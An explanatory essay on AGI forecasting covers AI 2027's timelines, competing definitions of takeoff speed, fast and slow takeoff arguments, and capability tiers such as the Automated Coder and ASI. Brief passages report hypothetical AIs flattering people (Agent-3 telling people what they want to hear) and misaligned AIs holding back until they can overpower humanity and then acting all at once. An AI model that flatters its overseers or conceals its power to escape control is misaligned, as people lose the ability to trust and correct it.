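Readers fixed on the year in the title more than on any other detail. It was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but by publication it was only the authors' mode, or most likely year. A mode can be much earlier than a median when a distribution is skewed to the right, meaning that it has a long tail of late dates. Forecasts of AGI usually have this shape, because AGI can't arrive before today but unexpected obstacles could delay it by decades. The numbers in this example are invented:

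| AGI arrives in | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 13% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 20%, with no year above 6% | 75% |
| After 2035, or never | 25% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, since no other year reaches 16%. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. This forecaster could correctly call 2027 the most likely year while betting three to one against AGI arriving by the end of it.

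The scenario originally mentioned the authors' later medians only in its first footnote, which described them as "somewhat longer" than the story and the scenario as "something like our mode". Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". By contrast, the authors called the story's pace during 2027 roughly their median guess, so the scenario combines a modal start date with a takeoff of about median length.

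Many journalists missed the distinction. AI Futures Project lists articles in the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* that implied the authors had been confident about 2027. Several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, then compared the old mode with newer medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026, so measuring from 2027 made the change look about a year bigger than it was. The group concedes that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and Lifland told Filan that the title *AI 2027* had probably contributed to the misunderstanding. To prevent more confusion, the authors added their November 2025 note on modes and medians to the scenario's foreword.

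### Which form of the objection stands

Nobody should expect *AI 2027* to come true as written, and *AI 2027* does not claim that it will. But nobody should expect an equally detailed slow scenario to come true as written either, so the objection about detail does not show that fast AI progress is unlikely.

The argument that detail makes a forecast less likely works as a warning to people who judge a future by how convincing its story is. Tversky and Kahneman point out that this method favours outcomes reached through a series of likely steps over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. Delay is often the second kind of outcome. Suppose five independent problems, such as a chip shortage or a war, each have a 15% chance of holding AI back for several years. No story about any one of them would seem very likely, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. A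 single gripping story of fast progress could easily seem more believable than any of the five. A scenario can show readers a path they had overlooked, which is a good reason to take the outcome more seriously. To decide how seriously, they need to look at evidence about the rate of progress and count the dull ways in which it could slow down.

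## What fast and slow takeoff mean

*Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate takeoff as one that takes months or years, and a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes to days. The research group AI Impacts lists these categories in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*. *AI 2027* is the usual example of a fast takeoff, but it is moderate by Bostrom's definitions. Its AIs take over coding in March 2027, and in the "race" ending superintelligence arrives nine months later.

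Other writers time a different stretch of progress, or measure the economy instead of the AIs, so the same person can expect a fast takeoff by one definition and a slow one by another.

### Four definitions

Bostrom's takeoff starts when a machine roughly matches an ordinary human adult in general intellectual ability and ends at "strong superintelligence", a level of intelligence vastly greater than that of all present-day humans combined. The categories matter because the length of the takeoff affects which responses are feasible, as *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, points out. A takeoff lasting decades gives governments time to try a policy and replace it if it fails, while one lasting a few days leaves people with only what they prepared in advance.

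Intelligence is hard to measure, so Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, used economic output. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an unprecedented economic boom.

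AI Impacts checked whether past growth counts as slow under a general version of this test, which requires a doubling in n years to follow an earlier doubling in at most 4n years. It found two apparent exceptions. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. Growth probably also failed the test between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, although records for that period are sparse. All growth since 3000 BC, including the Industrial Revolution, counts as slow, so a fast takeoff would break a pattern about 5,000 years old. Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, was the corresponding author for this check.

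A slow takeoff by Christiano's test could still feel very sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case where AIs are perfect substitutes for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, it grows from about 1% of human output to 100% in four years. With a little growth in human output, that more than doubles the economy. The next year, AI output reaches 300% of human output and the economy doubles again, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grew fivefold every year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when AIs produced only a third as much as humans. The economy would have grown by only about half in the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast.

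In 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dropped the labels "fast" and "slow" and estimated how many years takeoff would last. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains that one problem with the term "slow takeoff" is that such a takeoff can still be fast. Davidson defines takeoff as the period from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. A task counts once AI could readily do it, even if no employer has switched to using AI for it.

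Davidson's takeoff ends at human-level AI, roughly where Bostrom's begins. The two definitions are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues describe the takeoff in Davidson's model as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems, which is close to Bostrom's definition but isn't Davidson's main measure. Davidson's estimates also depend on which tasks are counted. Davidson gave a 25% chance of a takeoff in under a year when counting tasks across the whole economy, but 10% when counting tasks in AI research. Davidson expected AIs to automate research earlier, so a takeoff measured on research tasks would start sooner.

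The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff, to artificial superintelligence (ASI). This measure suits the group's expectation that automated AI research will drive everything else. But the group doesn't always use ASI as the end point. Lifland's comparison of the plans in *AI 2040* ends at an AI capable of taking control from humans, which might arrive earlier.

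### One path, measured four ways

The following path is invented. AIs become useful early but for years lack one ability, such as learning a job from months of experience.

- In January 2028, AIs could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks.
- In January 2034, an AI can replace an AI company's coding staff. Businesses adopt AI widely, and world output doubles by January 2038.
- On June 1, 2038, researchers add the missing ability, and AI matches human professionals at every cognitive task.
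- On June 6, 2038, the AIs reach superintelligence by both Bostrom's definition and AI Futures Project's.
- During 2039, world output doubles in a single year.

| Definition | What it measures on this path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | June 1 to June 6, 2038 | 5 days, which is fast |
| Christiano | A four-year doubling ends in January 2038, before the one-year doubling of 2039 | Slow |
| Davidson | January 2028 to June 2038 | 10 years and 5 months, longer than Davidson thought likely |
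| AI Futures Project | January 2034 to June 2038 | 4 years and 5 months, about six times as long as in *AI 2027* |

A comment under *Superintelligence 6* gives a reason to expect something like the jump in June 2038, which may look contrived. If an AI already has superhuman resources, such as speed, and the quality of its thinking is the last thing to reach human level, it will be more capable than a human as soon as its thinking reaches that level. But that alone wouldn't make it smarter than all of humanity within five days.

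Suppose now that governments keep AIs out of most workplaces until 2039, and world output grows by 3% a year until then. If the research continues on schedule, all the capability dates stay the same. But the economy no longer doubles before 2039, so the restriction changes the takeoff from slow to fast under Christiano's test, even though no AI improves more quickly.

### What people confuse with takeoff speed

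A timeline is a forecast of when a capability will arrive, and a takeoff length is the time between the arrival of two capabilities. One forecaster might expect human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence a week later. Another might expect an Automated Coder in 2027 and superintelligence in 2045. The second has a shorter timeline to powerful AI but a longer takeoff.

Takeoff length and timelines are related. If superintelligence arrives in 2035, a ten-year takeoff began in 2025, while a one-year takeoff begins in 2034. For this reason Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff seems to mean AI has a larger impact sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of the fast view, called this framing disingenuous. Christiano's claim holds if both sides expect superintelligence at the same date, but they often don't. The relationship also means that a forecaster who learns that today's AIs are more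 useful than expected could reasonably move to both a shorter timeline and a longer takeoff.

Speed is also different from discontinuity, which is a sudden jump above the earlier trend. A capability score that doubles every month rises about a thousandfold in ten months without any jump. Another score might jump tenfold overnight and then rise slowly for fifteen years. Many people use "slow" to mean smooth, and *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* criticizes this usage as confusing. Its author weakly expects smooth takeoffs to take less calendar time on average, because AIs that are already useful help produce better ones.

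AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that large jumps in technology have been rare, then examines reasons why AGI might be an exception. One is that humans are far more successful than other hominids, although little evolutionary time separates them. If the same is true of AI, a small improvement could have enormous effects. But evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas companies train even their weaker AIs to be useful, so the gap between an AI and a slightly better one may be much smaller than the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

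*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts another reply from Yudkowsky, that progress can look gradual in retrospect, once people know what to put on the graph, even if it didn't look gradual to anyone at the time. A smooth historical curve is therefore weak evidence that people will get a warning. The essay also argues that people who expect a slower takeoff should focus less on getting every technical detail right in advance and more on building the capacity to steer governments and companies.

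Davidson separates capability takeoff, which is how quickly AIs improve, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly their effects on the world grow. Davidson guessed that AIs would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He guessed that people would take about ten years to go from using AIs for 20% of economic tasks to using them for over 95%, because regulations, workers' resistance and ordinary caution would delay adoption. The ten-year guess assumes that the AIs do what humans want. If they don't, Davidson expected impact to grow faster than capability, because the AIs might have limited effects until they realize they can overpower humanity, and then act all at once.

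New technologies can spread slowly or quickly. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after companies began to adopt electricity. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The factory figure is the better guide to economic output, since signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a company around it. Sarma and colleagues add that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

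The public may also learn about an AI long after the company that built it. In Astral Codex Ten's account of *AI 2027*, AI companies probably release few new models during the takeoff, because they would rather spend their resources on speeding up AI research. The result is a data center full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world. Even a less extreme delay would distort what outsiders see. If a company improves its AI steadily but releases nothing for a year, outsiders would see a year of progress arrive all at once. Someone timing the takeoff from public releases could then conclude that it took a day.

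### The argument for a fast takeoff

Bostrom's argument starts from a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort people or AIs put into making a system smarter, weighted by how skilled they are. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While humans do most of the work, effort can grow only as fast as companies can find money and researchers. But at some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself. After that, each improvement in the AI increases the effort that goes into the next one.

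This feedback leads to a fast takeoff only if effort grows faster than the problems get harder. Suppose an AI's ability doubles in six months, and each doubling triples the available effort but makes the next doubling take twice as much work. The second doubling then takes four months and the third about 2.7 months. If this pattern never ended, infinitely many doublings would fit into 18 months, but real systems would hit physical limits first.

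*AI 2027* expects research effort to speed up AI progress even without more chips. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, according to Astral Codex Ten, so if AIs made algorithms improve ten times as fast and companies bought no more computing power, AI as a whole would improve about five times as fast. Companies could speed up algorithms this way without waiting for new factories or laws.

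The strongest objection is that research on algorithms needs computing power too. Researchers need experiments to find out which ideas work, and a thousand extra AI researchers can't run them if the chips are already in use. Smarter AIs might learn more from each experiment, but perhaps only once they are better than human researchers. In that case, a takeoff that depends on AIs learning more from each experiment couldn't start before AGI.

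The *AI 2027* team has two replies. The first is that researchers who think faster should get more done, even if extra researchers don't help. The second is a survey in which the team asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers and no extra compute. Most said somewhat faster, and the team argues that such small gains compound into a takeoff of about a year. "Somewhat faster" is weak evidence for that figure, because small differences in the initial gain and in how quickly problems get harder can decide whether the feedback loop speeds up or dies out. People now use measurements and models to argue about these quantities, which is a big improvement on arguing about whether feedback exists.

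*Superintelligence 6* doubts an earlier step in Bostrom's argument, that an AI project will soon reach the crossover. In its example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their time searching, this saves 0.05% of the company's working time, so its next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback becomes strong only when a project produces most of what it needs for its own work. This is a good objection to the idea that any useful AI would quickly improve itself, but it is weaker against *AI 2027*, where AIs take over coding and then most of the rest of AI research before the fastest progress begins.

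Another of Bostrom's reasons is weaker now. He suggested that a human-level AI could quickly become much smarter by reading the whole internet. A commenter on the guide asks why such an AI wouldn't have read most of it already, on its way to human level. Developers trained language models on huge amounts of online text long before the models reached human level at most jobs, so this source of sudden improvement is largely used up.

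### The argument for a slow takeoff

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI. He expects that version to transform the world. If so, the economy will be growing very quickly before superintelligence arrives.

The premise about usefulness is the weak point. Half the critical mass of uranium doesn't produce half an explosion, and an AI that can do 95% of a job might be worth little if nobody can trust it with the other 5%. The evidence so far partly supports Christiano. OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $20 billion in 2025 shows that people will pay a lot for AIs well below human level at many tasks. But that is only about 0.02% of world output, so it doesn't show that such AIs will double the economy before much better ones arrive.

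Other arguments for a slow takeoff rely on bottlenecks. According to Astral Codex Ten, sceptics expect a shortage of compute to limit AI progress, and factories and regulations to limit automation. In their scenario, slightly smarter AIs automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and the extra chips help make AIs a little smarter again. Each round takes years because companies have to build things, so the whole takeoff takes decades.

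*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that physical testing also limits how fast a takeoff can be. A more intelligent AI chooses better hypotheses and wastes fewer experiments on bad ones. But it can't make a cell divide faster, and it still needs experiments to show which hypothesis is right. Physicists, for example, predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. If a new technology requires nine experiments in a row and each takes two months, even an AI that never chooses a wrong experiment needs 18 months.

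Luuk illustrates this with a simulation. An agent that always picks the most productive hypothesis takes 902 units of time to make every discovery when tests are slow, and 9.4 units when they are fast. Luuk set the slow tests to take 100 times as long as the fast ones, so the roughly 95-fold difference mostly reflects that assumption. The simulation helps explain the argument, but evidence for it has to come from how long real experiments take and how many must happen one after another.

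Luuk acknowledges that purely digital work can escape the limit set by physical testing, because software tests run at computer speed. This exception is large because most AI research consists of writing code and training models. The need for physical tests would therefore slow what a superintelligence could build or discover in the outside world more than it would slow a company trying to create one. Large training runs also take time, but usually months rather than decades.

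Luuk calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow" if it takes months to years. The nine-month takeoff in *AI 2027* is slow by that standard, so someone could accept Luuk's whole argument against a fast takeoff and still think *AI 2027* gets the pace about right.

Even outside the data center, industry can be built up in years rather than decades. In the Second World War, the American government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later it was producing a bomber every hour. Scott Alexander uses this example on Astral Codex Ten to argue that superintelligences with money and government support could transform industry quickly. Ford had existing factories and workers to use, and superintelligences would too if they bought a car company. Alexander thinks three years may be the right comparison, but he is sceptical of the claim in *AI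 2027* that superintelligences could do it in one year.

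## Tiers: what work the AIs can take over

Forecasters can time a takeoff from an Automated Coder to superintelligence only if they can tell when each has arrived. For this they use tiers, which are named levels of capability defined by the work that an AI or a group of AIs can take over. Loose definitions cause a lot of confusion, since one person might say that AI can do a programmer's job when it writes most of the code, while another waits until a company could dismiss its programmers.

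### The original four tiers

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the takeoff supplement to *AI 2027*, defines four tiers, starting with the superhuman coder. A company has one if it could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A company with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 agents, and each would have to finish a job that takes the best coder 30 hours in about one hour. Speed is measured by finished tasks, so an agent that writes 100 times as fast as a human but wastes most of its attempts could fail to qualify. The compute limit rules out an AI that matches a good coder only by using a whole datacenter.

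Coding here means writing, running and monitoring the code for experiments, but not deciding which experiments are worth running. The next tier, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), has to do the best researcher's whole job, with the same 30-fold advantages in numbers and speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected coding to come first because it is easier to check. You can test whether a program works, but it can take a long time to find out whether a research idea was any good.

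They still gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a SAR, or very close to one, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines, and because a great engineer and a great scientist may differ mainly in what they know. At the other extreme, they gave a 30% chance that closing the gap would be a scientific problem, for example if research requires learning from far less data than coding does.

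The two highest tiers are the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which is vastly better than the best human at AI research, and ASI, which is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland define "vastly" using the gap between the median human and the best one. A SIAR's lead over the company's top researcher must be twice that researcher's lead over the median researcher. For ASI, the comparison is with professionals across a whole field.

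They measure these gaps in doublings. Suppose the median researcher's work is worth 1 and the top researcher's is worth 8. Going from 1 to 8 takes three doublings, so a SIAR has to be six doublings above the top researcher, and its work is worth 8 × 2⁶ = 512. That is 64 times as much as the top researcher's. Someone who took "2x" to mean twice as good would expect only 16. (The supplement also describes the requirement as "2 doublings more" than the top researcher's own lead. In this example that makes five doublings, or 256. The two descriptions agree only if the human gap happens to be two doublings.)

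AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), which replaced the original forecasting models, measures the gap in standard deviations, a unit for how far someone is from the middle of a group. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a SIAR has to be nine above it. On a bell curve, about one person in nine billion billion is that good, so the definition uses a hypothetical pool of researchers from an unlimited number of parallel Earths.

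This makes the tier depend on who works at the company, so the same AI could be a SIAR at one company but not at another. If a smaller company's best researcher is only two standard deviations above the median, a SIAR there needs to be only six above it, a level that about one person in a billion reaches. The definition of ASI reduces this problem by fixing the comparison group. The "median professional" means the median if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained for the job. Otherwise, a profession that admits only very able people would have a small gap between its median and its best members, and so a low bar for superintelligence.

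### Choosing between the staff and the AIs

The Automated Coder (AC) has since replaced the superhuman coder as the group's main coding milestone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The milestone no longer requires the AIs to be 30 times as fast or as numerous as human engineers.

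The test for an Automated Coder compares AIs working alone with humans working alone. Suppose a company's engineers would finish 100 projects a year without AI, the AIs would finish 110 without engineers, and together they finish 400. The company has an Automated Coder because 110 is more than 100, but it would still finish far fewer projects without its engineers. Continued hiring of engineers is therefore weak evidence that the tier is far away. Layoffs are also weak evidence that it has arrived, because a company might dismiss half its engineers if AI made the other half twice as productive.

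The share of code that AI writes is also a poor substitute for the test. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Cherny, who developed Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, hadn't edited a line of code by hand since November. But Cherny still checked the code and didn't think people could be "totally hands-off" yet. If the software would go wrong without those checks, the AI can't replace the engineer, even if it writes all the code.

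Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is also unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. The group now prefers to use coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at a factor of about 2 and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to about 20. The second figure is presumably so high because AIs will become very fast at most coding tasks before they can handle the last few without a human.

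*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now defines the SAR by a similar test against stronger human researchers. The SAR arrives at roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AIs than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AIs. This is still easier to meet than the 2025 definition, which required 30 times the numbers and speed. SAR forecasts from 2025 and 2026 are therefore about different AIs, and the change in definition explains part of any difference between their dates.

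*AI 2027* shows how much the wording can matter. In June 2027, OpenBrain's humans and AIs together improve algorithms ten times as fast as the humans would alone, and removing the humans would halve the pace of research. So the AIs alone would be about five times as fast as the humans alone. They therefore pass the 2026 test in June, unless a team of the world's best researchers could work five times as fast as OpenBrain's own staff. But a SAR doesn't appear in the story until August, because in June the best humans still have better research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Under the 2026 test, the AIs can apparently make up for their worse judgment by running as a huge number of fast copies.

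The AI Futures Project uses more formal definitions for its forecasts. These definitions evaluate the AI as if it were placed in the present day, so the standard doesn't change as AIs take over more work.

| Tier | What the AI has to do | Limit on compute |
|---|---|---|
| AC | Match the output of the company's human coders working without AI | 5% of the company's compute |
| SAR | Qualify as an AC, and match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the top researcher | 1% for research taste, plus the AC's 5% for coding |
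| SIAR | Beat the top researcher by twice the gap between the top and median researchers | Same as for a SAR |
| TED-AI | Fully automate 95% of American remote jobs, after three months of preparation with a large tech company's resources | Any 10% of those jobs on half of America's AI compute |
| ASI | Automate those jobs while beating the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional | None specified |

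TED-AI, or Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is the first tier in this table that depends on work outside an AI company. The AI doesn't have to do all the jobs at once, since there might not be enough chips, and it doesn't have to fix roofs or care for patients in person. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also describe TED-AI as able to automate "all white-collar work", which is stricter than the test in the table. That test leaves out one remote job in twenty, and those could easily be the hardest.

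AIs may not reach the tiers in the order the table lists them. An AI could be vastly better than humans at AI research but still worse than a good lawyer at law, or it could match top experts in every field without being far ahead of them in any. The group says its model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly, so its dates for TED-AI and ASI are less reliable than its dates for an AC.

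### The OpenAI, DeepMind and OECD ladders

OpenAI's ladder became public in July 2024, when Bloomberg reproduced an internal document. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists its five levels:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization.

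Quartz adds that a reasoner solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools, and that an agent can act for a user over several days. OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2.

These are short descriptions without tests. Axios pointed out that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI itself. Goldman (2024) noticed in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that AGI isn't on the list, although OpenAI's mission is to make sure that AGI benefits humanity. The company defines AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". An AI that could do everything a large organization does would probably qualify, but AIs might also outperform most individual workers before they could run an organization together. OpenAI said in September that its GPT-6 Astra marked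 the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). It isn't clear from that phrase which of the five levels the model has reached.

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, from 2023, separate how well an AI performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the lowest performance level is "emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "competent" AI is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Each level applies to both narrow and general AIs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an example of a virtuoso narrow AI. The general AIs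 of around 2024 had reached only the emerging level.

The percentiles make this ladder more precise than OpenAI's, but someone must still decide which tasks count. Suppose an AI is at the 99th percentile on 70% of tasks and at the 20th on the rest. It is a virtuoso AGI if "general" means most tasks, but not even a competent one if "general" means nearly all tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, concludes that the link between percentiles and levels should be specified more fully. The paper rates the ladder highly for grading autonomy separately, since an AI that gives expert answers may still need a person to ask every question.

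Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two categories, narrow and general, and propose five degrees of generality. DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), lists the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match and describes a way to evaluate AIs on them.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes indicators that rate AI on nine human abilities, such as language, social interaction and physical manipulation. Each ability has its own five-level scale, and there is no overall level. More than 50 experts spent five years developing the scales. Level 5 is equivalent to human ability, and an AI has to perform accurately and consistently to reach any level. In late 2024, the best AIs scored 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge and memory, and 2 for the other five.

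A follow-up OECD paper compares these scores with the abilities that different occupations require. The smaller the gap, the closer AI is to having those abilities. This makes the indicators more useful than a single overall AI level for predicting which jobs AI will affect first.

But the OECD's scales stop at human level, so *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which presents the OECD's four scenarios, can only score superintelligence as ">5". An AI slightly better than humans and one 64 times as good would get the same score. The AI Futures Project's tiers distinguish several kinds of AI at or above the level of the best humans, but none below an Automated Coder (AC). In the OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario, AIs in 2030 still need detailed prompting and review, while in "Progress Slows" they are useful assistants on jobs lasting hours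 or days. The AI Futures Project's tiers would probably label both only "below AC", so comparing slow scenarios requires something like the OECD's scales.

### From one assistant to a company of AIs

OpenAI's top level describes an organization, whereas most of the other tiers describe skill. A thousand brilliant AIs might be unable to finish a large project together, and good procedures might let a thousand mediocre ones run a call centre well. It therefore helps to have separate tiers for organization, based on how much of the dividing, checking and combining of work people still do. The names below are not from *AI 2027*, but its story passes through similar stages.

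| Organizational tier | What people still do | Closest point in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Give one AI small jobs and check the results | Early 2026: Agent-1 resembles a "scatterbrained employee" who needs careful management |
| Managed team | Divide a project among several AIs and combine their work | January 2027: every OpenBrain researcher manages a team of AIs |
| Automated department | Set goals and judge results, while AIs manage other AIs | June 2027: the AIs doing research have their own subdivisions and managers |
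| Automated company | Approve major decisions, as a board of directors does | September 2027: OpenBrain's humans can barely follow what Agent-4 is doing |

The June arrangement inside OpenBrain seems closer to a department than to the giant corporation of AIs that *AI 2027* already calls it, because the AIs do research while humans still make the company's major decisions. Agent-3 has started to suggest how to divide up resources and deal with the government, but its habit of telling people what they want to hear makes it less useful for decisions whose effects are hard to judge. By September, *AI 2027* describes the Agent-4 copies as a "corporation-within-a-corporation", and people at OpenBrain say "Agent-4 thinks that" to refer to the whole collective rather than any one copy.

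Running more copies doesn't produce this unless the copies coordinate. Otherwise they may work on unrelated jobs or repeat the same one. To finish one large project, they have to divide it into parts, share what they learn and catch each other's mistakes. Suppose a project has 1,000 parts, and each copy gets its part right 99% of the time. The chance that all the parts are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If a second copy checks each part and fixes 99.9% of the errors, the chance rises to 99%. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and if the checker fixes only 90% of the errors, the chance is only 37%.

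Shared memory is another part of coordination. In the story, when human researchers propose an idea in June 2027, they often learn immediately that the AIs tested it in depth three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. A human company could keep such records too, but its employees would have to find and read them. AIs can also do things no human company can, such as copying a worker who has just learned something useful, or merging workers.

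*AI 2027* treats coordination as a skill that AIs have to learn. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best humans at designing and carrying out experiments, yet large organizations of Agent-2 copies are "not very effective". OpenBrain then trains Agent-3 on research problems that it has to solve with a thousand other copies, and all of them get a higher score if the joint result is more impressive. The story explains little about why this works. A group score makes it hard to tell which copies helped, so the training could easily take longer in reality than the few months it takes OpenBrain.

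*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) explicitly requires coordination at its upper levels. To reach "Baby AGI", an AI must benefit reliably from coordination, with a score of at least 0.5. "Full AGI" requires a score of at least 0.7 and the ability to direct teams of agents and humans. An AI that matched human professionals at every task but couldn't work in a team would therefore not qualify as "Full AGI".

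The test for an Automated Coder (AC) also includes some coordination, though less obviously, because AIs that replace a whole coding staff have to divide up the work, review it and fit it together. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 but keeps its engineers to manage the teams of Agent-3 copies. An AC can be slower than a superhuman coder and run in fewer copies, but if the Agent-3 copies couldn't have managed without the engineers, an AC has to be better at teamwork.

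### AIs with uneven skills

Tiers work best when an AI's skills improve together, and so far they haven't. In 2025, AIs performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, but using a computer remained hard for them. For the "Progress Stalls" scenario, Hobbs and colleagues doubled the 2025 time horizons, measured at a 50% success rate, to three hours for challenging mathematics and three minutes for computer use. The 2025 horizons were therefore about 90 minutes and 90 seconds, a 60-fold difference.

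OpenAI's ladder assumes that AIs will become reliable agents (level 3) before they become innovators (level 4). Suppose an AI proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but loses track of an office project after a day and can't reliably file an expense report. Its discoveries put it at level 4, but it fails level 3, which requires acting for several days.

DeepMind's levels handle the case better, because they can rate the AI as a superhuman narrow mathematician and perhaps only an emerging general AI. This is accurate, but an employer can't learn from it which ordinary tasks the AI will fail at. On the AI Futures Project's ladder, the AI is certainly not a TED-AI. If its coding projects fail in the same way, it is also below an Automated Coder and has no tier, even though it may be transforming mathematics.

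An overall score can hide a weakness that keeps an AI from taking over a job. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tests AIs in ten cognitive domains and gives GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult. It describes the AIs' abilities as "jagged" and long-term memory storage as a particularly serious weakness. If the ten domains count equally, an AI with perfect scores in the other nine and zero in long-term memory storage would get 90%, but it couldn't learn a job over several months.

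Even the OECD's nine scores average over big differences. Hobbs and colleagues note that the best AIs are excellent at retrieving large amounts of information but mostly can't keep learning after training, and the same indicator covers both abilities. They also wrote variants of their scenarios to allow for uneven progress. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", AIs get better at problems such as coding and mathematics but can't combine many tasks to reach a larger goal. Its scores differ from those of the main "Progress Stalls" scenario by only one point on one indicator, even though AI in this variant might prove theorems and still need constant supervision.

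In a takeoff forecast, the weaknesses that matter most are those that slow AI research. An AI that can't calm an angry customer isn't an AGI in the ordinary sense, but it could still be a SAR, whereas one that can't learn from months of failed experiments might be stuck below that tier even if it proves many theorems. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 in January 2027 is nearly as good as the best humans at carrying out experiments, but only as good as the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists at choosing them. No single level describes both skills, and OpenBrain still needs its human scientists because Agent-2 is worse at choosing experiments.

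## Counting copies and their speed

How much work a company gets done with an AI of a given tier depends on how many copies it runs and how fast they work. On the same chips, running more copies means running each one more slowly. A scenario that gives only the number of copies or only their speed therefore doesn't establish how much work they can do.

### Why faster copies mean fewer copies

A language model writes one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. For each token, the chips have to move the model's weights and the copy's cache from memory to their processors. The weights are the same for every copy, while the cache is a stored record of the text that a particular copy has read and written so far. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how much text the world's AI chips can produce, explains that moving this data usually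 takes longer than the arithmetic. Writing speed therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chips can move per second.

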